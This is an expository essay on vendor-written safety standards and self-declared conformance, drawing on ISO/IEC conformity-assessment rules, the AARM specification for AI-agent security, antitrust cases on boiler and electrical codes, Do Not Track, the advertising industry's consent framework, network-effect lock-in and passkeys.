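# Vendor-written safety standards and self-declared conformance in emerging technology markets

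## Standards, conformance claims and the question they raise

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a product or an organisation can meet or fail to meet. Public authorities and international committees write some standards, but in new technology markets the firms that sell the products often draft the requirements themselves, build them into their own products and then declare that those products comply. These are vendor-written standards. Conformance means meeting a standard's requirements, and a self-declaration is a supplier's own statement of conformance. Vendors have long written standards and declared their own conformance in web security, payment systems and online privacy. More recently, they have started doing so for software that supervises AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools rather than only producing text.

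Airia (2026), a company that sells such software, announced on 3 August that its product conforms to Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which it described as an open standard governed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It also called the product's protections "independently verified". A hospital's purchasing officer who reads this learns that the standard exists and that Airia claims to meet it, but not who chose the requirements, whether they cover the dangers a hospital cares about, who checked the product, or what would happen to Airia if the claim were wrong.

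The officer may learn little even from a true claim. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord, and not the heating element, will not help a buyer who wants an electrically safe pot. The manufacturer could truthfully claim full conformance and still sell a pot that gives people shocks.

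### How a standard comes about

Specialists use the word "standard" more narrowly than sellers do. Carnahan and Phelps take their definition from ISO/IEC Guide 2, an older vocabulary of the field, under which a standard must be a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Much of what vendors call a standard begins as a specification, a technical document that sets out what a system must do, whether or not a standards body adopts it.

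Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Technical committees write a draft, and at least 75 per cent of the national bodies voting must approve it before publication, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004). Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, contrast ISO's rigid voting procedures and rules on balanced representation with the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical protocols. Rough consensus does not require a count of votes, and a proposal can go ahead over some remaining objections.

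Consortia write standards faster than traditional standards bodies do. Abdu and Jacobs trace consortia to around the 1980s, when small groups of private firms began to write standards outside those bodies. They saved time by skipping deliberation among many kinds of stakeholder, so they served a narrower and more uniform set of interests. A consortium therefore has difficulty representing a wider range of interests without slowing down.

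The quickest way to create a standard is for a single firm or person to publish a specification and invite others to use it. A specification published this way can later move to another organization. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), the specification that Airia cites, has one named author, and the compliance company Vanta later donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance. A buyer therefore cannot tell who decided a standard's definitions from the name of its current owner.

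### Who checks, and what the check is worth

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), provides the common vocabulary for checking conformance. Conformity assessment is any activity that establishes whether an object meets stated requirements. Someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and someone reviews it and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, someone issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. Repeat checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid. A test report is evidence but not an attestation, which also requires a decision and a statement.

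Who carries out the assessment matters most to a buyer. In a first-party assessment, it is the organisation that provides the product. ISO/IEC also counts designers, owners, investors and advertisers as first parties, along with any outside consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control, so an assessment by someone from another company can still be first-party. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. Regulators who enforce product law to protect the public are also second parties. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

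In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, including freedom from conflicts of interest. An auditor whose income depends on the firms it audits can be independent of each of them and still have a reason to be lenient, so a buyer has to ask about both.

An attestation's name depends on who makes it. A first-party attestation is a declaration, a third-party attestation about a product is a certification, and second-party attestations have no name of their own. "Verification" covers any confirmation, by objective evidence, that a claim is true, so a supplier can verify its own claims. In Airia's phrase, only the word "independently" suggests that someone else did the checking, and a buyer would need to know who the verifier was and what ties it had to the seller. ISO/IEC 17000 also states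 that an attestation does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, so if a statement of conformance binds the firm that makes it, the obligation comes from another source.

ISO/IEC 17050, published in 2004, sets out rules for suppliers' declarations of conformity. ISO confirmed its first part again in October 2025. The declaration must identify the issuer, the product and the exact standards it refers to, carry a date and an authorised signature, and note any limits on its validity. It must rest on the results of an appropriate assessment, which the supplier may carry out itself. The issuer is fully responsible for the declaration and for the product's actual conformity, even if it cites an outside laboratory's results. A declaration for a series of similar products covers each one as delivered. The supplier also needs a procedure for re-examining the declaration when the product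 or the standard changes, which is demanding for software that changes every week.

ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, that the person who reviews the evidence not be the person who signs. They also reject the popular term "self-certification" because it invites confusion with the work of certification bodies.

A second part of the standard requires the supplier to keep design documents and assessment results in a form that lets a reader trace the declaration back to them. Under ISO/IEC (2004), regulators can get these documents on request, while other parties "may" receive them at the supplier's discretion. The hospital's purchasing officer therefore has no right to see the evidence unless the purchase contract creates one. Following ISO/IEC 17050 is itself voluntary, and a firm does not commit to it by announcing conformance in a press release.

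A self-declaration can still be useful, because certification costs money and delays products, and it may not be worthwhile for a low-risk item. Carnahan and Phelps write that people generally use a supplier's declaration when the consequences of nonconformity are low, when there are suitable penalties for selling nonconforming products, or when those products can be taken off the market. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, similarly calls for more oversight and more independence as perceived risk increases. A new technology market fits these conditions badly. Nobody may yet know how serious a failure would be, and if no specific law covers the product, penalties and removal have to come from contracts, general consumer law or some private party with power over the market.

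Testing and certifying bodies can themselves be checked through accreditation. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of accreditation as third-party attestation that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. European Union law gives the task to national accreditation bodies, as European Accreditation explains, but ISO/IEC 17000 also accepts accreditors whose authority comes from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme. An industry group could in principle write a standard, run the scheme for certifying products against it and appoint the body that accredits the certifiers. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the rules for accreditors, so a system meant to improve on self-declaration still relies on it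 at the highest level. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another, provides some outside scrutiny of accreditation bodies.

### Three meanings of "open"

Airia called AARM an open standard, and the adjective can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense, a standard is open if anyone may read it without paying. AARM is open in this sense, and its Creative Commons licence also lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit to the author. Many formal standards are not free to read. Standards Australia charges 81.04 Australian dollars for ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), a six-page document that sets the rules for suppliers' declarations.

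A standard is open in a second sense if anyone may build a product that follows it without permission or a fee. Making the text free does not guarantee this, because a patent can cover the method it describes, and Creative Commons licences grant no patent rights. Formal bodies do not guarantee it for all their standards either. ISO warns in the foreword to its standards that parts of a document may be covered by patents and that ISO takes no responsibility for identifying them.

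In the third sense of "open", outsiders can vote on what the requirements are. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes a "participant" in a conformity assessment scheme, who works under its rules without any part in making them, from a "member", who is involved in developing, revising or approving them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, the page of the working group now in charge of the specification, invites members who will "help shape" the threat model and the conformance requirements. This offers more than a right to read the specification, but whether members could outvote the founding firms depends on the group's decision rules, which cannot be inferred from the word "open".

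A firm can offer the first two kinds of openness and withhold the third. It has good commercial reasons to do so, since free text and free implementation help its definitions spread. By contrast, ISO charges for its document but puts it to a formal vote, in which only national bodies can vote.

### Why vendors write first, and what may follow

When a technology is new, most of the people who understand it in detail work for the companies that make it. Abdu and Jacobs observe that many technical experts in AI work in industry, not government. Vendors can also move faster than a committee of national bodies, and faster still than a legislature. Where no law yet defines a safe product, buyers want a definition they can put into a contract. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that two years of threat lists and governance principles for AI agents had not defined what a security system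 for agents must do. Vanta similarly argues that without a shared specification, every vendor invents its own framing. Vanta is hardly neutral, since it donated the specification it was defending, but buyers still cannot compare two products whose makers describe safety in incompatible terms.

Other motives are less public-spirited. Abdu and Jacobs describe firms that use standards as marketing, and powerful companies that press for complex requirements because complexity burdens smaller competitors. A firm can also compare its own tests to established standards to argue that legislation should wait. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that industry-led standards and audits of AI lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They want an independent board to maintain the standards continuously. They argue by analogy with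 aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and do not measure the effects of vendor-written standards. They also make a prediction that is easier to test, that a standard written for today's AI systems will be inadequate within a year. If they are right, vendors keep their advantage in speed only as long as they keep revising their standards.

These considerations support two rival hypotheses about what vendor-written standards do.

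One view is that vendor-written standards raise the safety baseline, the level of protection that the weakest products provide. Before a standard exists, a careless vendor can describe its product as favorably as a careful one. Afterwards, buyers can ask both for the same list of protections, and the careless vendor has to improve or lose sales. On this view, the vendors' commercial motives for writing the standard matter little as long as the weakest products improve.

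The other hypothesis is definitional lock-in, in which a standard's choice of what counts as safe becomes hard to change, whether or not it was a good choice. The first authors naturally describe the kind of protection they know how to build. Other firms then design products around that description and buyers copy it into contracts, so adopting a better idea later means changing those products and contracts. The risk depends partly on how the requirements are written. Carnahan and Phelps compare two standards for water pipes. One sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer. The other requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes a steel pipe however well it performs. They recommend the performance form where possible, though a vendor that sells copper pipe may prefer the standard that requires copper.

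Evidence that a standard raised the baseline would show the worst products improving after it was introduced, on an independent measure such as the rate of successful break-ins or the results of outsiders' tests. Ideally, it would also compare them with similar products that the standard did not affect, since security often improves for unrelated reasons. A growing list of conformant products would not be enough, because careful firms may sign up first while the weakest products stay the same.

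Lock-in would become visible when someone tries to change the definition. Strong evidence for it would be a requirement that stayed in force for years after critics had shown it was wrong or obsolete, or a product that could not qualify even though it protected users at least as well by another method. A close match between the requirements and the features already sold by the vendors who wrote the standard is weaker evidence, since they may have built those features because they work. If the vendors promptly revised a requirement even though the change hurt their own products, that would count against lock-in.

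A standard may produce both outcomes. It may also produce neither, because voluntary standards can become ineffective when too many of them compete, as Abdu and Jacobs note. Raising the baseline depends more on actual conformance than lock-in does. The baseline rises only if the weak products really change, so the declarations have to be mostly true or someone has to catch the false ones. Lock-in requires only that enough firms adopt the standard's terms, which they can do without meeting any of its requirements.

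## How the authors of a standard decide what counts as safe

Poorly chosen terms can do lasting harm even when few products conform to the standard. Drafters choose the terms in stages, and at each stage even an honest drafter can drift towards terms that fit what their employer already sells.

Authors usually begin with scope, meaning the products and risks the standard will cover. If the standard leaves out a class of products, the makers of those products don't have to change anything. This problem came up in 2013 during work on Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to follow a user around the web. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, ran the drafting group. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) reports that one proposal covered only browsers, and that some members worried about what this would mean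 for tracking on mobile devices.

Definitions can narrow a standard further. If a standard defines "tracking" as keeping a list of the pages someone has visited, a company that deletes the list but keeps a profile of that person's interests does not count as tracking them.

Authors also need a threat model, a view of which dangers the product must withstand. In 1980 nearly all the tubing that carried electrical wires through American buildings was steel, and a manufacturer had just begun to sell a plastic version that it claimed was less prone to short circuits. There was also scientific reason to worry that plastic tubing would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Without inventing a danger, an author who thinks mainly about smoke will prefer steel, and one who thinks mainly about short circuits will prefer plastic.

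Next, the authors decide which requirements are mandatory. Internet specifications mark this with fixed terms. A product that breaks a "must" does not conform, a "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, and a "may" leaves the choice open. A vendor can write "must" for the features it has and "should" for those it lacks. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final Do Not Track text, says that browsers must generally leave the signal off until the user chooses it, a rule that mattered greatly to advertisers. It sets no mandatory limits on a website's tracking when the signal arrives.

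The draft then needs approval, and the rules on who may vote and what majority is required determine how much organising a firm has to do to win the vote. After approval, when buyers ask whether an unusual product meets the standard, the people who answer are often those who wrote it.

### Choosing a friendly or a strict standards body

A vendor that expects one committee to resist its draft standard can take it to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, a "sponsor" is a firm that promotes a technology and wants users to adopt it on profitable terms. Users cannot judge the technology's quality, so the sponsor asks a certifier, here a standards body, to examine and endorse it. Some certifiers care mostly about users, while others give more weight to the sponsor's profit.

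Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model compactly. A user who adopts the technology gains

U = a + b + c

where *a* is its known attractiveness compared with the alternatives, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier discovers, and *c* is the value of the sponsor's concessions, such as free patent licences. The sponsor's profit, π, falls as concessions rise. The certifier endorses the technology if

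a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0

where α is the weight it gives to the sponsor's profit. A friendlier certifier has a higher α and so accepts a lower *b*. Users know α, and they read an endorsement as news that *b* passed that certifier's threshold. They adopt only if the average *b* above the threshold leaves them no worse off.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are no concessions, the sponsor's profit is 1, and *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If *a* is −0.1, the sponsor can go to a friendly certifier with an α of 0.9. This certifier endorses the technology whenever *b* is at least −0.8, which happens nine times in ten. The average *b* among endorsed technologies is then 0.1, just enough to persuade users. If *a* is −0.4, the same certifier's endorsement implies an average *b* of only 0.25, so users ignore it. The sponsor then has to choose a stricter certifier with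 an α of 0.6. Users believe that certifier's endorsement, but it endorses only six times in ten.

So sponsors of strong technologies pick friendly certifiers and concede little, while sponsors of weak ones need strict certifiers and larger concessions. This contradicts the common suspicion that a friendly committee means a bad product. An earlier version, Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, even concluded that regulation could not improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards.

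That conclusion depends on the assumption that users know how friendly the certifier is. A hospital that mistakes an industry alliance for a neutral body will trust its endorsement too much, and the vendor of a weak product can then profit from a friendly certifier. The basic model also counts only the interests of sponsors and users, so it leaves out a patient harmed by a product the hospital bought.

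Chiao and colleagues tested the predictions on 59 standards bodies, almost all in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. As predicted, bodies oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and the relationship was stronger where sponsors had many bodies to choose from. But the concessions concerned patents, and the sample excluded bodies that had already failed. The results support the model's account of bargaining over licences and offer little evidence on how sponsor-friendly bodies treat safety.

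### A boiler code and a packed meeting

Two American antitrust cases document, in unusual detail, how firms bent safety standards against a competitor.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). A boiler without enough water can explode, so the code required a device that shuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point of a gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered the market with a version that had a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

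John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself and classed it as "unofficial", so the full subcommittee did not have to see it. In the reply, which went out on ASME stationery, he warned that a delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This reasoning was poor, because a manufacturer could mount the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

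Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 the responsible committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. Customers still resisted the product, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value. ASME had meanwhile investigated internally and cleared everyone without discovering James's part in the original letter. His part came out in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

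The US Supreme Court held ASME liable because its officers had acted with its apparent authority, and because only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. The Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by safety considerations. The code's written requirement was close to the performance form that Carnahan and Phelps recommend. It set the water level at which the fuel had to be cut off but did not specify the mechanism. This did not protect Hydrolevel, because two officers could still decide how the requirement was interpreted.

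The dispute over steel and plastic tubing ended in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association revises the National Electrical Code every three years, and many state and local governments adopt it with little change. After one of the association's professional panels approved plastic tubing for the 1981 edition, the proposal needed only a simple majority of the members attending the 1980 annual meeting.

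Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied, the largest maker of steel tubing, supplied 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director, and the group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because it found that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

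A jury found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, to be tripled under antitrust law. It also found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. Allied argued that it was in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and that antitrust law does not apply to lobbying. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that a private body made up partly of competitors is not a legislature, and that following the body's rules is no defence if those rules fail to keep interested members from biasing the result.

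The 1984 edition allowed plastic tubing in buildings of fewer than three storeys, so the vote only delayed its use in those buildings. This compromise fits the concern about toxic smoke in tall buildings far better than a complete exclusion does. The two cases can't show how common such conduct is, because they reached the Court only after someone found out and sued.

### Do Not Track and the meaning of "tracking"

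The Do Not Track talks were open and heavily documented, and the parties disagreed in public. Consumer groups had proposed a "Do Not Track List" in 2007, modelled on the American list for refusing telemarketing calls. Browsers began to add a signal in late 2010, and the W3C's group first met in September 2011. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry body, had its own opt-out programme. In February 2012, at an event held by the White House and the Federal Trade Commission, it promised to start work on adding browser signals to that programme.

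Advertisers were mostly prepared to stop showing targeted advertisements in response to the signal, while consumer groups and the Commission wanted companies to stop collecting the data. The group's June 2013 draft defined tracking broadly, as keeping or using data after a web request was complete if the data could be associated with a particular user or device, and then listed permitted uses. The DAA proposed a definition limited to the web addresses a person had visited across unrelated sites, when linked to that person or device.

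Under the DAA's wording, a company could delete the addresses and keep scores derived from them. A Yahoo representative gave the example of a browser identifier with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could keep using those scores to choose advertisements after the user turned on Do Not Track, because the scores fell outside the definition. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair of the group, objected that the proposal restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out did.

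The W3C memorandum also records why the industry's position changed. Fewer than two million Americans had used the DAA's opt-out by April 2013, according to one of its critics. By July, a lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, reported that 20 to 25 per cent of users were sending Do Not Track signals and that the industry expected about half to do so soon. The lawyer said that treating the signal as an opt-out was "no longer tenable". The advertisers narrowed their definition as the cost of a broad one rose, which is better evidence of self-interest than a definition that merely suits its author's business.

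The group's co-chairs rejected the DAA text as a basis for further work that month. The DAA and co-chair Peter Swire left the group, as Consumer Watchdog reported in *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. In a September draft, the W3C (2013) acknowledged that the group still had no agreed definition of tracking, so a site could not say with confidence whether it was tracking.

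The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different "contexts", and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context meant the sites and services controlled by one party. Smaller advertising networks saw this definition as a threat. A lawyer for the Network Advertising Initiative, in remarks republished by Consumer Watchdog, said that the only incentive it created was "to become a big first party", meaning a company whose own sites people visit on purpose. Doty (2015), replying to a similar complaint for the W3C, said that competition issues were outside its remit and that the definition also covered first-party data moved to a new context. Still, a large company could combine data across all the services it openly owned, which a small network with no popular sites could not do.

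The final text let websites name whichever "compliance regime" they claimed to follow. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) offered one set of practices to which a server "may claim adherence". All the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal by 2018, but too few recipients acted on it (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018). The group closed on 17 January 2019, citing insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support (W3C, *Tracking Protection Working Group*). Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month (University of Oxford, 2020). Advertisers had failed to establish their definition, and users had gained almost no protection.

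In October 2020 a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations revived the idea with Global Privacy Control, a simple browser signal that asks a site not to sell the user's data or share it for advertising. California's privacy regulations require the businesses they cover to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. In October 2025 California enacted the Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers to offer users an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027.

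California law defines "sell" and "share", so the signal's legal meaning does not depend on advertisers' agreement. The protection is narrower than the one consumer groups sought in 2013, because a site may still collect data about its own visitors. But a company can no longer avoid the definition by leaving a working group.

### The advertising industry's consent standard

IAB Europe, the advertisers' own trade association, wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework and launched it in 2018 to help companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The framework sets out the purposes for which companies may ask to use data and the legal grounds they may rely on. A website's consent pop-up records the visitor's choices in a short code, the TC String, and passes it to advertising companies.

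The framework therefore contained the industry's own view of what counted as valid permission. It accepted "legitimate interest" as one legal ground, which under the GDPR lets a company process data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that this ground did not justify the profiling involved and that the pop-ups described the processing too vaguely. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to bring the framework into line with the law. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it had only written a standard and did not control anybody's data.

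The Brussels Market Court, which hears such appeals, referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the TC String is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also held that an association can share legal responsibility as a "joint controller" if it sets binding rules for how its members handle such data, but that this responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertising companies do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine. It found IAB Europe jointly responsible for the TC String, though not for the later advertising.

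By then IAB Europe had changed the definition. A 2023 version no longer let companies rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. The original definition had lasted about five years and changed after a regulator ruled against it. This is moderate evidence of lock-in, because IAB Europe gave up a term that suited it, but only under legal pressure.

### What vendors know, and what better procedures could change

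Vendors can reply that they know things outsiders do not. The W3C charter for the Do Not Track group called the advertising industry's input on its practices and business models "essential". Justice Powell, dissenting in the Hydrolevel case, pointed out that ASME's members had produced a boiler code of about 18,000 pages and answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions about it every year. It is hard to see who else would do that work. Powell feared that triple damages over one fraudulent answer could cripple a nonprofit body.

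Vendors' knowledge is a good reason to include them, but a weaker reason to let them decide, because outsiders can often check what vendors claim to know. Advertisers told the Do Not Track group that they needed a year of detailed browsing records to prove that they had delivered advertisements. The head of the industry body behind that requirement then told the group that the body had waived it when asked to for privacy reasons. University researchers also offered technical criticism of the advertisers' scoring proposal that the co-chairs considered credible.

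In October 2026 a coalition of civil society groups published ten *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, aimed mainly at the voluntary standards that companies use to report and cut their climate emissions. More than 40 organisations and experts backed them, according to World Resources Institute's *WRI Welcomes New Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* (2026). The principles are too recent to have a track record, but the older disputes give some idea of the problems they would identify.

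Balanced voting would have helped most in the tubing case. If an association groups voters by interest and prevents any one group from dominating, recruiting another hundred steel employees gains nothing. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for web certificates, counts the votes of certificate issuers and browser makers separately. The result depends heavily on how an association defines the groups. Allied's recruits included its independent sales agents, whom a careless association might have listed as distributors. The *Principles* therefore ask for definitions precise enough to keep broad categories from hiding commercial influence.

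Funding disclosure would have helped less. The *Principles* ask standards bodies to publish who funds them, how much they receive and on what conditions. But the steel companies paid the recruits' fees and expenses, which an association's accounts might record as ordinary membership income. The proposed public registers of interests cover people on governance and technical bodies, so they would have listed James but not the 230 voters, and for James they would have shown only his employer. ASME also needed a rule against officers answering questions they had helped to write.

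Publishing reasons is the easiest of these remedies to adopt. The *Principles* call on bodies to explain how they dealt with each stage's comments, including the ones they rejected. The W3C co-chairs did much of this in 2013. They set the rival definitions side by side, named the people who objected and explained why they had rejected the DAA's text, so any reader could see that the text would have let targeted advertising continue. If ASME had required the same of Hardin, he would have found it much harder to send his "unofficial" reply.

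The World Resources Institute, which co-hosts a widely used standard for counting greenhouse gas emissions, says that even the strongest voluntary standard has limited impact if nobody uses it. Fair procedures can make vendors less likely to use a standard, since a vendor that loses a vote may leave. The advertisers could walk away from the W3C because nothing obliged them to honour its signal, and better voting rules would not have changed that.

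## How building a standard into products spreads it and makes it hard to replace

A vendor that cannot win a vote on a standard can still build its own specification into its products. If millions of people already use those products, most of them will follow the specification without having chosen it.

### From specification to default

A specification often starts to spread when its vendor publishes a reference implementation, which is working software that meets the requirements and that other developers may copy. Microsoft and Nvidia have done this for controlling AI agents. Copying the code saves a small company months of work, but the company also adopts the vendor's interpretation of every ambiguous sentence in the specification. Where the text and the code differ, developers tend to follow the code, because their products have to work with other products built on it.

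Vendors can also bundle the standard's code with a platform, such as an operating system or a cloud service, so that customers get it with something they already have. Whether the platform turns the code on by default strongly affects the safety baseline, since the people with the least protection are often those who never open the settings menu. Browser makers used defaults to push websites towards encrypted connections. The Do Not Track rule instead limited use of its signal by leaving it off until a user chose it.

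Other suppliers then connect their products to the platform and support the same specification. The specification eventually appears in procurement checklists, because purchasing officers who need a list of requirements often copy one that most suppliers already meet. A supplier with a different and perhaps better method then has to argue for an exception. No one has to show at any stage that the requirements reduce harm.

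### Why a better standard may fail to displace an older one

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets in which a product is worth more to each buyer when more people use it or a compatible product. They found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility with rivals, while firms with small networks favour it. Safety standards can have these network effects too. As more organisations adopt a standard, more auditors learn it, more suppliers connect to it and more customers recognise it.

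Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 hospitals use an early security standard. Each gets $10,000 of value from the standard itself, plus $200 for every hospital that uses it, counting itself. Then a stronger standard arrives, worth $16,000 by itself and the same $200 per user. With *n* users, the value to each hospital is

early standard: V = 10,000 + 200*n*

stronger standard: V = 16,000 + 200*n*

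If all 100 hospitals moved, each would be $6,000 better off. But each hospital decides for itself, and its result depends on how many others have already moved.

| Hospitals that have already moved | Value to the next hospital if it stays | Value if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $16,200 |
| 20 | $26,000 | $20,200 |
| 35 | $23,000 | $23,200 |
| 99 | $10,200 | $36,000 |

Nobody wants to go first, so the weaker standard survives.

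A sponsor could pay hospitals to move one at a time. The first needs $13,800 to be no worse off. Each later one needs $400 less, because every move adds a user to the new standard and takes one from the old. After 35 hospitals have moved, the rest follow without payment. The subsidy comes to $245,000, and the hospitals' combined gain is $600,000. Delay makes this much more expensive. If 200 hospitals had adopted the early standard, the sponsor would have to pay the first 85 a total of $1,445,000, more than the $1,200,000 that all 200 would gain.

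A regulator could instead order 35 of the original 100 hospitals to move. Each would drop to $23,000 until the others followed, then rise to $36,000. The order needs no subsidy, but the regulator has to be right that the new standard is better. If the new one were worth only $8,000 by itself, an order covering all 100 hospitals would leave each $2,000 worse off.

A platform owner with enough customers can have the same effect through a software update, even if the new standard is no better than the old one. A vendor that switched 53 of the 100 hospitals by default would lead the rest to switch too, even if its standard were worth only $9,000 by itself.

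The hospitals in this example look only at who has already moved. If they could predict one another's choices, they might escape. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard, but firms with incomplete information can. They called this "excess inertia". A credible guarantee might then work better than a subsidy. A sponsor could promise to compensate early movers if too few others followed. If every hospital believed the promise, they would all move and the sponsor would pay nothing.

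Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, added that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs of a gradual transition, and that a temporary price cut can keep a new entrant out permanently. They also described how a market can switch too readily and strand users of the old standard. A hospital whose equipment tied it to the early standard would end up with $10,200, about a third of what it had before.

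Chance may decide which standard gets ahead. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), technologies improve as more people adopt them, and small random events can determine which one wins. The winner need not be the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. The subsidy in the hospital example depends on figures that no real sponsor would know so exactly.

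Other economists think these models exaggerate the problem. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. The owner of the stronger standard could pay for the first 35 moves and recover the money from later sales. This works less well for a standard that nobody owns, or whose owner cannot charge for it. The survival of an old standard also doesn't prove that keeping it is a mistake. If moving cost each hospital $7,000 in retraining and new contracts, all of them would be right to stay.

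Compatibility can remove the trap without a subsidy. If products built to the two standards worked fully together, a hospital could count all 100 users whichever standard it chose, and it would gain $6,000 by moving alone. But Farrell and Klemperer conclude in *Coordination and Lock-In* that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, because it is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) find, however, that firms that start with similar numbers of users choose compatibility as long as network effects are not too strong.

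### What an open licence leaves with the author

An open licence lets anyone copy a standard's text, improve it and publish a rival version, but the rival starts with no users, like the stronger standard in the example.

The original author usually keeps other powers. Owning the trademark lets it decide which products may use the standard's name. Writing the test suite, the set of checks that a product must pass, lets it settle in practice what an ambiguous requirement means. Controlling version numbers lets it decide when a change becomes official, and planning the roadmap lets it know before its competitors which features the next version will require.

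Donating a standard to a foundation can transfer control of it, depending on what the donor hands over. A foundation that owns the trademark can keep the standard going if the donor goes bankrupt, and can stop the donor from denying the name to a competitor. Rivals are more willing to build on a standard that the donor can't take back. However, the donor's engineers often stay on as editors because they know the text best, and the donor's products already fit the definitions. A buyer who learns that Vanta donated AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance still needs to find out who appoints the editors and who controls the tests.

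### Passkeys

Passkeys are an example of a security standard written by vendors that can also build it into most of the world's phones and browsers. A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device holds the private key, and the website holds only the public one. To log in, the user unlocks the device with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the device signs a message that the website can check.

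The browser offers a passkey only to the site it belongs to, so a fake site cannot collect anything reusable. One-time codes lack this protection. *Unauthorised Trades in Securities Accounts Reach 139 in October* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) describes "real-time phishing", in which victims enter a password and then a one-time code on a fake site, and criminals immediately use both on the real site.

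The FIDO Alliance, an industry association whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, developed the specification behind passkeys with the W3C. The three companies then built it into their operating systems and browsers. By October 2024, users could sign in to more than 12 billion online accounts with passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance. In September 2026, the British government began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its login service (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

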